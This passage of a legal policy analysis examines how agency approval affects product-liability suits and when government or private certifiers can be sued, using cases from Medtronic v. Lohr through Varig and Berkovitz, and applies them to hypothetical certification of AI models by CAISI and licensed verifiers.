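Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her Medtronic pacemaker failed. She blamed the wire connecting it to her heart. The FDA had cleared the wire in 1982 as equivalent to older ones, while warning Medtronic not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the wire's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that she could sue over the design, because the FDA had only compared the wire with older products and so hadn't required any particular design. By five votes to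 four, the Court also let her sue over the manufacturing and the warnings. The FDA had rules on both, but they applied to devices in general and didn't address any danger specific to this wire.

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery and injured him. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. This catheter had gone through premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the company. The FDA had approved this specific design and label, and Medtronic couldn't make any change affecting safety without the agency's permission. A verdict requiring a different design would therefore have added a state requirement to the federal ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence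 in everything from design to marketing, if they would hold the manufacturer to more than the FDA required.

FDA approval doesn't bar claims that hold a manufacturer to the same requirements the FDA set, which lawyers call parallel claims. If Medtronic had made the catheter with thinner walls than the FDA approved, Riegel could still have sued, because state law would only have given him a remedy for Medtronic's violation of a federal rule.

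Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, thought a jury would see only the patient a device injured, while the FDA also weighs the patients the device saves. Because the alternatives were worse, the agency once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, found it hard to believe that Congress had taken away patients' right to sue in a law meant to protect them from dangerous devices. Bathaee, in *The Supreme Court's Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, also criticizes the ruling for giving the makers of defective devices broad immunity. A commentary on FindLaw notes that the presumption against preemption, on which *Lohr* relied heavily, had become much weaker by 2008, when the Court decided *Riegel*.

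### Drug labels

A year after *Riegel*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label the FDA had approved, even though Scalia's point about juries applies equally to prescription drugs and the FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as it reviews devices.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine and nausea. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her right forearm. The label warned about this danger but didn't tell clinicians to use a slow drip, which would have been much safer. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

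In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to three. Congress had written a preemption clause for devices but none for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to show that it couldn't obey both federal law and the Vermont verdict. It failed because an FDA rule lets the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterward. The majority treated the manufacturer as responsible for its label at all times, reasoning that the FDA couldn't closely watch all 11,000 drugs on the market and that manufacturers usually learn about new dangers first. Wyeth would have won with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

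In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that patients couldn't sue generic drug makers for inadequate warnings, because those makers must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it alone. They could have asked the FDA for a better label, but the majority didn't think that was enough to allow the suits. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug could therefore have different rights to sue, depending on whether the pharmacist had given them the brand or the generic.

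### The Roundup case

The Supreme Court applied *Riegel* to a different agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell had used Roundup, a weed killer, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The EPA had approved that label and had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer. It maintained that conclusion after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

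The federal pesticide statute, in almost the same words as the device statute, forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that a company must use the label the EPA approved and needs the agency's permission to add a hazard warning, so Missouri could not require a warning that federal law barred Monsanto from adding on its own. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Monsanto's owner, Bayer, which faces thousands of similar lawsuits.

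Justice Jackson's dissent, which Justice Gorsuch joined, relied on a clause under which registering a pesticide with the EPA is only "prima facie evidence" that it complies with the statute's registration rules. Such evidence is enough to prove a point unless someone rebuts it. The statute separately prohibits selling a pesticide without the warnings needed to protect health. Jackson argued that Durnell was only asking Monsanto to obey that prohibition, so his claim was a parallel one. To show that an approved label could still break federal law, she noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't mention that the product could leak onto the user, and soon afterward penalized Monsanto for selling the product without adequate labeling.

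Kavanaugh replied that the clause applied only to the EPA's own enforcement, and that it dated from a time when the government had to register almost every pesticide companies submitted. He also stressed that Monsanto wasn't relying on registration alone, because the EPA had specifically decided that these labels didn't need a cancer warning. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS* therefore reads the ruling as covering at least the risks the EPA has evaluated.

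An earlier pesticide case, *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), supports that reading. Farmers claimed that a pesticide had stunted their crops, and the Court didn't block their claims about its label. Kavanaugh later explained that the EPA had approved the pesticide without checking whether it worked, so there was no EPA judgment on that question for state law to contradict.

The quality of the agency's review mattered less. Durnell's lawyer told the justices that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026). A federal appeals court had also thrown out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. Durnell's claim still failed because Monsanto had to use the approved label.

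| Case | What the agency decided | What the maker then had to do | Preemption clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | The device was equivalent to an older one | Follow rules written for devices in general | Yes | Patient can sue |
| *Riegel* | This device was safe and effective enough to sell | Keep to the approved design and label | Yes | Most claims barred |
| *Wyeth* | This drug and its label were acceptable | Use the label, but free to strengthen warnings at once | None for prescription drugs | Patient can sue |
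| *Durnell* | This label needed no cancer warning | Use the label and get permission to add a hazard warning | Yes, for labels | Warning claim barred |

*Wyeth* shows that a thorough review doesn't bar lawsuits by itself, and *Lohr* shows that a preemption clause doesn't either. A thorough review still matters indirectly, because an agency that studies a product closely is more likely to make specific decisions about it. The law firm Dechert expects *Durnell* to affect over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, since similar preemption clauses cover their labels.

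### When the company deceives the agency

An approval may rest on false information. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a consulting company had lied to the FDA to get bone screws cleared. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for use in the spine. The consultant then helped the manufacturer apply again, claiming that the screws were for arms and legs, and the FDA cleared them. Surgeons put the screws in spines, which the patients said had been the plan all along.

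The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the patients. It reasoned that deceiving a federal agency is a matter between the company and the agency, which can investigate, seek penalties or refer the case for prosecution, and may have good reasons to do none of these. The Court also worried that companies would send the FDA too many unnecessary documents if every omission could lead to a lawsuit. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought the case would have been different if the FDA itself had already found fraud and acted to remove the screws from the market.

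*Buckman* doesn't prevent a patient from using a company's lies as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. But it created a serious problem for a 1995 Michigan law that gave drug makers the broadest immunity in the country. Under that law, an injured patient couldn't win a product liability case if the FDA had approved the drug, and the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the maker's control. There was an exception for bribery, but the main one applied when a company had intentionally withheld or misrepresented required information and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn its approval.

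To use the main exception, a patient had to prove fraud on the FDA, which looked much like the claim the Court had rejected in *Buckman*. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Two years later, the appeals court in New York disagreed and let Michigan patients sue over the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court took that case and split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings standing. Patients suing in Michigan's federal courts therefore still needed an FDA finding of fraud to use the exception, which legislators had probably considered an important safeguard.

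Until Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023, its residents could lose a lawsuit that people in Ohio injured by the same drug could win.

A legislature that gives certified AI developers immunity with an exception for fraud could repeat this mistake. If a state wrote the exception and CAISI issued the certificate, a developer accused of hiding test results could cite *Buckman*. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the exception into federal law, as it did in the SAFETY Act. A state could also reduce the risk by certifying developers itself, since a dishonest developer would then have deceived a state agency. The risk is less clear with private verifiers licensed by the federal government, because a court might have to decide whether lying to one of them counts as lying to the government.

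### Does less liability make products less safe?

The effect of *Riegel* on patient injuries is hard to measure. The 2008 decision reduced liability for approved devices but not for cleared ones, so a researcher could compare injuries from both kinds before and after it. But manufacturers take years to design a device, so any effect would appear slowly, and the FDA was changing its oversight over the same period. The FDA's injury reports are also unreliable for this comparison. Manufacturers learn about some injuries from lawsuits and then report them, so fewer lawsuits could mean fewer reports even if just as many patients were hurt.

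Michigan's law is also hard to study. Drug companies sell the same products nationwide, and only about 3 percent of Americans live in Michigan, so immunity there would hardly have changed a company's decisions about safety.

Small aircraft provide a better experiment. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. The manufacturers had already built those planes and could hardly change them, but owners and pilots could still decide how carefully to fly. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the law to measure how owners and pilots responded to losing the right to sue.

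In their model, both the manufacturer and the owner can prevent a crash. If the manufacturer pays a share s of a loss L, a precaution that cuts the chance of a crash by one percentage point saves the manufacturer 1 percent of sL and the owner 1 percent of (1 − s)L. A lower s therefore makes owners more careful and manufacturers less careful, so crashes could rise or fall overall. Manufacturers had already taken their precautions on planes that were more than 18 years old, so the data on those planes show only how owners responded.

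In their main comparison, Helland and Tabarrok used a sample of 20,000 aircraft followed from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes older than 18 with younger ones, before and after the law, adjusting for age, model and year. They found that losing the right to sue cut the yearly chance of an accident by about 11 percent, from roughly 74 accidents per 10,000 planes to 66. A second comparison, limited to planes that turned 18 after the law passed, gave nearly the same figure. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as expected if the law caused the reduction. In the published version of the study, the reduction is about 13.6 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

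Owners and pilots also changed their behavior in ways that fit the explanation. They wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often, and they flew much less at night. The finding on night flying is less certain, because the survey of flying hours covered only two years after the law passed and didn't separate planes by age.

The evidence has other weaknesses. A simple comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a drop of about 15 percent, but it wasn't statistically significant. Some of the improvement may also come from people flying less. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent, which could account for nearly half of the 11 percent if the planes that went out of use had flown as much as the rest. They probably hadn't, so reduced flying likely accounts for less than that.

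More importantly, the study can't show whether immunity makes manufacturers careless, because it was designed to exclude anything they did. Its result is about people who lose the right to sue, so it is useful for AI only where potential victims can protect themselves. The hospital in the earlier example might keep better backups if it knew it couldn't sue the developer, but people exposed to an engineered virus couldn't do much to protect themselves.

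Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied the same industry and found a different way liability could do harm. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to those expenses, and estimate that the resulting aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led some buyers to build their own planes, which crash more often. The estimate depends on attributing most of the fall in sales to liability, although fuel prices, a recession and a large stock of used planes probably contributed.

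Medical malpractice offers more direct evidence of how liability affects the people who cause harm. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that hospitals in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 generally became less safe for patients, compared with hospitals in states without new caps. But Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no evidence that care got worse after states limited damages, though they did find signs that it improved where the law began to hold doctors to a higher standard. Both studies used hospital records, which can miss injuries or reflect changes in how staff record them. Malpractice insurance also weakens the effect of liability on doctors, because their premiums often depend more on their specialty and location than on how careful they are.

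Together, these studies somewhat support the worry that a developer with immunity would take less care, but none comes close to measuring how much less. The results on clinical standards also suggest that what the law requires of people may affect their behavior more than how much they have to pay.

### Would an adherence certificate bar a lawsuit?

Suppose Congress passed a law that required developers to follow their safety frameworks, had CAISI certify that they did, and barred states from adding "different or additional" safety requirements. The developer in the hospital case has its certificate, and the hospital argues that the developer should have tested the model with ordinary hacking software.

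The hospital should be able to sue, even with that clause in the statute. CAISI checked only that the developer ran the promised test, so, as in *Lohr* and *Bates*, the agency hasn't answered the question the jury would consider. The developer would point out that federal law required it to follow a specific framework. But the developer wrote that framework itself, and it was free to run a better test than it had promised, just as Wyeth was free to strengthen its warning. It could therefore have satisfied both CAISI and the hospital.

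A certificate of adequacy would give the developer a stronger argument that lawsuits are barred, because CAISI would have examined the testing plan and found it good enough. The developer could compare that finding to the EPA's decision on cancer warnings, but the comparison would be incomplete unless the law also stopped the developer from changing its tests without permission. Such a law would be a bad idea, because the developer might have to wait months for approval to test for a newly discovered way to misuse a model.

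The certificate would also do little against a parallel claim. Suppose the developer's logs show that it ran only six of the ten practice attacks it had promised, and CAISI missed this. The hospital could argue that the developer broke its own framework, which federal law required it to follow. Even *Riegel* allows this kind of claim, because a court asks whether the manufacturer did what the FDA required. CAISI's certificate would be evidence that the developer had complied, but the hospital could use the logs to show that it hadn't. A certificate of adherence only helps the developer answer claims that it fell short of its standard, not claims that the standard was too low, which *Riegel* bars when the FDA has approved the standard.

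Congress could still strengthen the certificate by writing immunity into the statute. Even without immunity, *Durnell* makes the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause riskier for victims who accuse a developer of failing to disclose a danger, because all nine justices accepted that a duty imposed by a tort verdict can count as a state requirement. The victims' best argument would still be that the bill exempts generally applicable laws from preemption.

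Justice Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decision can override state law at all, since the Constitution gives that power to laws and treaties, and agencies make neither. No other justice joined his opinion. If others came to share his doubts, a developer would find it even harder to argue that a private verifier's certificate should override a state's negligence law, unless Congress had clearly stated the certificate's legal effect.

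## Varig Airlines and Berkovitz: when victims can sue the government certifier

If a certificate stops a victim from suing a product's maker, the victim may want to sue the certifier instead. When the certifier is a US government agency, the victim usually loses unless the agency skipped a step that the law or its own rules required.

### How Congress opened the government to lawsuits

Until 1946, someone injured by a careless federal employee often had to ask Congress for a private bill awarding compensation. That year, the Federal Tort Claims Act let people sue the United States for its employees' negligence wherever "a private person" would be liable under the law of the place where the employee acted. The victim must first file a claim with the agency. If the agency won't pay, the victim can sue, but a judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

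The act also lists exceptions where the government keeps its immunity, and two matter most for certifiers. One covers any claim based on a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused that discretion. The other covers claims arising out of misrepresentation. Early drafts of the act protected some regulators by name, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress replaced those names with the discretionary function exception, which protects policy decisions by any agency.

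### The fire on the Boeing 707

On July 11, 1973, a fire broke out in a rear lavatory of a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots managed to land, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and many of the victims' families believed that the fire had started in the bin for used towels, and alleged that the bin couldn't contain a fire, although federal rules required it to. The predecessor of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 707's design in 1958, so the airline and families sued the United States for approving a plane that they said broke the government's own rules.

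The Supreme Court heard the case together with one about an air taxi that caught fire near Las Vegas in 1968, killing all four people on board. The FAA had approved the installation of a gasoline-burning heater in the cabin, and the trial judge found that the heater's fuel line violated FAA rules. The plane's owner, who had bought it partly because of that approval, had won in the lower courts.

The FAA couldn't have checked everything. One manufacturer estimated that certifying a new wide-body aircraft involved about 300,000 engineering drawings and 2,000 engineering reports, and the agency had fewer than 400 engineers. So it required manufacturers to do all the tests and inspections, and it spot-checked the results, looking more closely at less experienced companies. It also let some manufacturers' employees examine designs on its behalf, an arrangement that became notorious after the Boeing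 737 MAX crashes. The record contained no evidence that anyone acting for the government had looked at the towel bin or the heater.

Chief Justice Burger (1984), writing for a unanimous Court, held that the discretionary function exception barred both suits. He wrote that the FAA's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". When an agency decides how closely to supervise companies, it must balance safety against limited staff and money, and a court that found the spot checks inadequate would be second-guessing that balance. The exception also protected the individual inspectors, because the agency's manuals let them judge how far to trust each manufacturer.

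Writing about *United States v. Varig*, Rice (1985) complained that the opinion further confused the law on careless inspections, but courts still follow it. In 2012, a federal appeals court in *Holbrook v. United States* relied on the discretionary function exception to reject a claim over an FAA inspector's certification of an aircraft.

An AI developer's test records can be far too long for a small certifying agency to read in full, so it would have to sample them. The Court's reasoning in *Varig* would protect the government from lawsuits over both the decision to sample and the choice of what to read.

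### The polio vaccine

Kevan Berkovitz was two months old in May 1979 when he swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralyzed and unable to breathe without a respirator. A federal agency concluded that the vaccine had caused it. His family settled with Lederle and sued the United States for licensing the vaccine and releasing the lot that contained his dose.

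The government argued that the exception protected everything a regulator does. Marshall (1988), in *Berkovitz et al. v. United States*, rejected this for a unanimous Court, because the exception mentions "discretionary" functions, not regulatory ones. He set out a test with two parts:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception doesn't apply.
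2. If there was a choice, was it the kind of judgment that involves public policy? If not, the exception doesn't apply.

The result depended on exactly what the family accused the government of doing.

| Allegation | Could the claim proceed? |
|---|---|
| The agency licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that Lederle had to submit | Yes |
| It never decided whether the vaccine met the safety standards, or found that it didn't and licensed it anyway | Yes |
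| It decided that the vaccine met the standards, but was wrong | Only if officials couldn't properly weigh policy in making that decision |
| It had a firm policy of testing every lot and blocking those that failed, but knowingly released a bad one | Yes |

The Court decided only that the exception didn't justify dismissing the case at that stage, without finding that any of this was true. The last row matters because the regulations didn't require the agency to test every lot. By adopting a strict policy of its own, the agency could have given up an immunity it would otherwise have had.

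### How much room officials have

The Court widened the exception again in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991, reproduced on FindLaw). Thomas Gaubert was chairman and largest shareholder of a Texas savings and loan association. Federal regulators pressed the association to replace its managers, then advised the new ones on matters as routine as salary disputes. After the new directors announced that the association's debts far exceeded its assets, Gaubert sued the government for $100 million. He argued that the exception covered high-level policymaking but not the day-to-day running of a business.

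The Court disagreed. If the rules give an official a choice, a court must presume that the official based the decision on policy. What the official was actually thinking doesn't matter, as long as the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis". The Court said the exception would not cover an official who causes a car crash on the way to a meeting, because the choices involved in driving aren't based on regulatory policy. It also gave the example of mathematical calculations, some of which may involve no choice at all.

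Justice Scalia agreed that Gaubert should lose but would also have asked whether weighing policy was part of the official's job. Under his test, a dock foreman who decides to store fertilizer in tightly packed bags isn't making policy, even though a cabinet secretary who makes the same decision may be.

Sisk (2025), in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, argues that lower courts now accept policy reasons that government lawyers invent after the accident. *Susceptible to Faulty Analysis* (1997) proposed protecting only officials who had the authority to weigh policy and actually did so. That limit would matter for certification because, under a broad reading of *Gaubert*, an examiner who stopped reading test logs out of boredom could be protected on the grounds that someone else might have stopped to save staff time. Some courts resist that conclusion.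 In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the exception wouldn't cover a prison employee who failed to inspect gym equipment out of laziness or inattention.

### Is a wrong certificate a misrepresentation?

A certificate is a statement, so the government could also argue that a lawsuit over a wrong one arises out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house because they relied on a careless federal appraisal that overlooked serious defects. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't recover the excess. The Court reasoned that the appraisal had harmed them only because they believed it, and that the misrepresentation exception covered careless misstatements as well as deliberate lies.

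In *Block v. Neal* (1983), by contrast, the Supreme Court allowed the suit. Onilea Neal had borrowed money from a federal agency to build a house in Tennessee. The agency's inspector visited during construction and reported that the work matched the plans, but the house turned out to be full of defects. Neal could sue because she claimed that the agency had supervised the builder carelessly, which would have been wrong even if the inspector had never written a report.

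The two cases suggest that the answer depends on how a certificate caused the harm. If a bank bought an AI model because CAISI had certified it, and then had to replace it at great expense, its claim would resemble the one in *Neustadt*. The hospital in the earlier examples never relied on a certificate, so its complaint would be that careless examiners let a dangerous model through, which is closer to *Block*. The appeals court in *Varig* accepted a similar argument from the victims, but the Supreme Court didn't decide the point because the other exception was enough to end the case.

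### The need for a duty under state law

Even if neither exception applies, the victim needs a claim that would succeed against a private certifier. Showing that the government certifier broke a federal rule isn't enough by itself, because the Federal Tort Claims Act bases liability on state law. If CAISI's examiners worked in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, a court would start with Maryland law, which might require it to apply the law of the state where the harm occurred.

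Victims of careless inspections usually rely on the "Good Samaritan" rule in section 324A of the second Restatement of Torts. Someone who undertakes to provide a service that others need for their protection is liable for physical harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk, if they took over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them. The appeals court in *Varig* thought that California would apply this rule to a private company that certified aircraft.

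The hospital might not meet the physical harm requirement. Its lost income probably wouldn't count, and courts could disagree about whether corrupted data does. Patients who were injured because the shutdown delayed their treatment would meet the requirement.

Victims may also struggle to prove that refusing the certificate would have prevented the harm. A manufacturer can't sell an unlicensed vaccine, so if the agency had refused the license, Kevan Berkovitz wouldn't have received that dose. But if certification is voluntary, an AI developer can release its model without a certificate, so the hospital would have to prove that the developer would have fixed the model or held it back if CAISI had refused. Victims suing the certifier would therefore have a stronger case under a law that required a certificate before release than under one that merely rewarded developers for getting one.

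### Three failures by an AI certifier

In the original hospital example, the certificate was correct, so the hospital would have no complaint against the certifier. Suppose instead that the model got into four of the ten practice networks, twice the limit in the developer's framework. The developer released the model anyway, and CAISI wrongly certified that the developer had kept its promises. The table shows how the discretionary function exception would apply to three explanations of CAISI's mistake.

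| What CAISI did | Did its rules leave a choice? | Was the choice one of policy? | Exception applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of only three tests because the developer had a good record, and missed the break-ins | Yes | Yes, how to use limited staff | Probably |
| Repeated none of the developer's tests, although its manual required the examiner to repeat two | No | Doesn't matter | No |
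| Read every log but entered the four break-ins as one | Hardly | No | Probably not |

The first claim would probably fail under *Varig*. It would have a chance only if CAISI's rules had fixed the number of logs, or if the hospital could persuade a court that the examiner had simply been lazy.

The second claim has the best chance of getting past the exception, because *Berkovitz* applies almost directly. CAISI's lawyers would look for any flexibility in the manual. If the wording was that examiners "should normally" repeat two tests, or if a supervisor could waive the requirement, the claim would start to resemble the first. The hospital would also have to show that repeating the tests would have revealed the break-ins.

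The exception shouldn't bar a claim over the misreading either, since no policy could justify copying a number wrongly. But most disputed results would be harder to classify. If the model had stolen a password but never used it, the examiner would have to decide whether that counted as getting into the network. Under *Berkovitz*, the trial court would have to determine whether CAISI's examiners were applying a technical definition or weighing how much risk to tolerate.

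The second and third claims would probably also survive the misrepresentation exception, because the hospital is complaining about the examination and didn't rely on the certificate. Whether they would succeed is much less certain. If certification was voluntary, both could fail because there was no duty under state law, or because the hospital couldn't prove that CAISI's mistake caused the shutdown. If the law forbade release without a certificate, patients injured in the shutdown would have a reasonable case.

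These rules give an agency a reason to keep its manual vague. If CAISI makes a test compulsory for its examiners, victims can sue when the examiners skip it. Developers may also keep their frameworks vague, so the certifier might have neither clear commitments to check nor a clear method for checking them. Congress could at least make the methods specific by writing the essential tests into the statute.

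### California's immunities

A hospital suing a state certifier in California would start in a weaker position. *Immunities for California public entities and their employees* (Arjang and Allen, 2016) explains that public bodies there aren't liable for injuries unless a statute makes them liable. Three sections of the state's Government Code give certifiers further protection.

Section 818.4 shields public bodies from liability for injuries caused by issuing or refusing a license, certificate or similar approval, if the law lets them decide whether to issue it. In *Morris v. County of Marin* (1977), the state supreme court held that the section protects only discretionary decisions, much as in *Berkovitz*. State law required the county to check that a builder had insurance for injured workers before giving him a permit. The county issued the permit without checking, so an injured worker could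 sue.

Section 818.6 protects public bodies from liability when they fail to inspect property for safety hazards or legal violations, or inspect it carelessly. *CA Gov't Code Section 818.6*, on Public.Law, refers to "any property". The state could argue that a model is property, but the word fits less well for an audit of whether a company follows its own procedures. *The Broad Immunity for Negligent or Omitted Inspections Trumps Public Entities’ Liability*, from the law firm Rutan, describes a case in which a court of appeal applied the section broadly. It ruled for Los Angeles even though the city had known about a landslide hazard and still issued building permits that violated its own regulations. The state supreme court later ruled for the city as well.

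Section 818.8 protects public bodies from liability for their employees' misrepresentations, including intentional ones. In *Harshbarger v. City of Colton* (1988), homeowners claimed that inspectors had told them a house met the building code even though the inspectors knew it didn't. The court held that the city was immune. Employees lose their immunity if they act with actual fraud, corruption or malice, but the public body remains immune.

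The section also covers simple arithmetic errors. In *Jopson v. Feather River Air* (2003), an air quality agency miscalculated the pollution credits a ranch had earned by burning less farm waste and issued 470 tons too many. Correcting the mistake cut the price of the credits by $831,360, according to the copy of the opinion in ELR (2011). The ranch couldn't recover the money. A federal agency would have had trouble calling that calculation a policy decision, but it could still have used the misrepresentation exception, because the loss was financial and came from relying on the certificate.

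California courts don't treat every failure to communicate as a misrepresentation. In *Johnson v. State* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held that a foster mother could sue over a parole agent's failure to warn her that the youth he placed in her home might be dangerous. An injured patient's position is closer to the foster mother's than to the ranch's.

Under SB 813, the state will only designate IVOs, so section 818.4 would probably protect the state if it carelessly chose a bad one, but the IVO has no such protection.

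### Do private verifiers share the government's immunity?

A private firm that examined developers for the federal government might claim some of the government's immunity. The idea comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company wasn't liable, because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the company had done only what the government told it to do.

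A contractor loses this protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Supreme Court held this in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), a case about a marketing company that had arranged recruiting texts for the US Navy. According to Mondaq, one text reached Jose Gomez, who was 40 and outside the Navy's target age group, and who said he hadn't agreed to receive it. The justices disagreed about another issue in the case, but none disputed this point, according to the Reason Foundation's *How Does Privatization Affect Government Liability?*.

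The U.S. Supreme Court's *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) narrowed contractors' protection further. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Colorado. Detainees sued because GEO made them clean the common areas without pay and paid them $1 a day for other work. The trial judge found that the government's contract hadn't told GEO to adopt these policies. GEO tried to appeal immediately, claiming an immunity that would spare it a trial. All nine justices ruled against it. Justice Kagan wrote that "sovereign immunity belongs alone to the Government". *Yearsley* gives a contractor only a defense that it did what the government lawfully told it to do. If a judge rejects that defense, the contractor must usually wait until the case ends to appeal.

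An IVO that a developer hires would rarely have even this defense. A government license allows it to examine developers, but doesn't direct it to do so carelessly. Kagan also notes that the Court had earlier refused to apply *Yearsley* to a negligence claim because the government hadn't authorized the carelessness. The defense might help a firm if CAISI had ordered it to use a particular test, the firm had run the test carefully, and the test itself was flawed.

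Outsourcing the work could therefore help victims, because they could sue the private firm for careless choices that *Varig* would have shielded from lawsuits if CAISI had made them. They couldn't sue the government for the firm's mistakes, because the Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't cover contractors.

For the largest harms, the FRONTIER Act would reverse this by giving a private reviewer more protection than the government that licensed it. If CAISI skipped a compulsory test and the model then caused a catastrophe, victims might be able to sue it under *Berkovitz*. But if the reviewer was a licensed IVO, its immunity under section 5(q) would bar nearly all their claims against it.

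### Certifiers in British law

The British government gave up its general immunity in the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. British courts mostly ask whether the certifier owed the victim a duty of care, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, how close their relationship was, and whether imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Their answers have varied with who was suing and what they had lost.

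In *Philcox v. Civil Aviation Authority* (1995), the owner of an aircraft that crashed sued the regulator for certifying it as airworthy. The Court of Appeal held that the regulator owed him no duty, because he was responsible for keeping his aircraft safe and the regulator's job was to protect the public from owners who didn't. A developer that sued a certifier for missing the developer's own mistakes would face the same objection.

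In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), a passenger was injured when a light aircraft crashed on a test flight. The aircraft had been built from a kit, and its gearbox didn't suit its propeller. An inspector for the Popular Flying Association, a private body with official responsibility for such aircraft, had certified it as fit to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care because the inspection was meant to protect people like him and he had suffered a physical injury.

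In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held by four votes to one that a classification society, a private organization that checks whether ships are seaworthy, owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost when a ship sank. The ship's hull had cracked during a voyage, and the society's surveyor first called for permanent repairs but then let it sail with temporary ones. It sank within days, with cargo worth about $6 million. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and the majority worried that liability would make classification societies more defensive.

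If UK AISI wrongly certified a model, an injured patient could cite *Perrett*, while a company that lost money would have to show why *Marc Rich* doesn't apply. But the patient's case would be weaker than the passenger's in *Perrett*. An inspector knows that a few people will board a particular aircraft, while a model could hurt almost anyone. Also, criminals caused the harm in the hospital example. In *N v. Poole Borough Council* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a public body generally has no duty to protect people from harm by others unless an exception applies, such as when it has taken responsibility for the victim's safety.

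### Immunity, compensation funds and limited waivers

The best argument for immunity is that a certifier has to choose what to check, and after any accident it is obvious what it should have checked. If courts could award damages for each gap, the agency might check everything defensively, take years over each certificate, or refuse to issue any, which an AI agency could do if it had no legal obligation to certify anyone. The developer is also usually most to blame, since it knows its model better than the certifier does and earns money from it.

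The argument that liability would ruin the agency is less convincing, because a judgment against the United States usually comes out of a general Treasury fund, not the agency's budget. This also weakens the case for liability, since damages the agency doesn't pay give it little reason to be careful. Compensating victims is a better reason to let them sue than deterring carelessness at the agency.

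The government's immunity is hardest to defend when the same certificate also protects the developer. If the certificate bars the hospital's claim against the developer, and *Varig* bars its claim against CAISI, the hospital loses both claims because of an examination it had no part in.

A compensation fund could pay victims without proof that the certifier was careless. The federal vaccine program mentioned earlier taxes each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, and pays people for recognized injuries without requiring proof of fault. If one certified AI model in 50 caused a $40 million loss, a levy of $800,000 per certificate would cover the losses, before administrative costs. A flat levy wouldn't reward careful developers, so the fund would have to charge more to those with bad records.

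The fund would also have trouble paying for catastrophes. A 1 percent yearly risk of a $10 billion disaster costs $100 million a year on average, but the fund would need the whole $10 billion when the disaster happened. The government or developers would have to cover the shortfall afterward.

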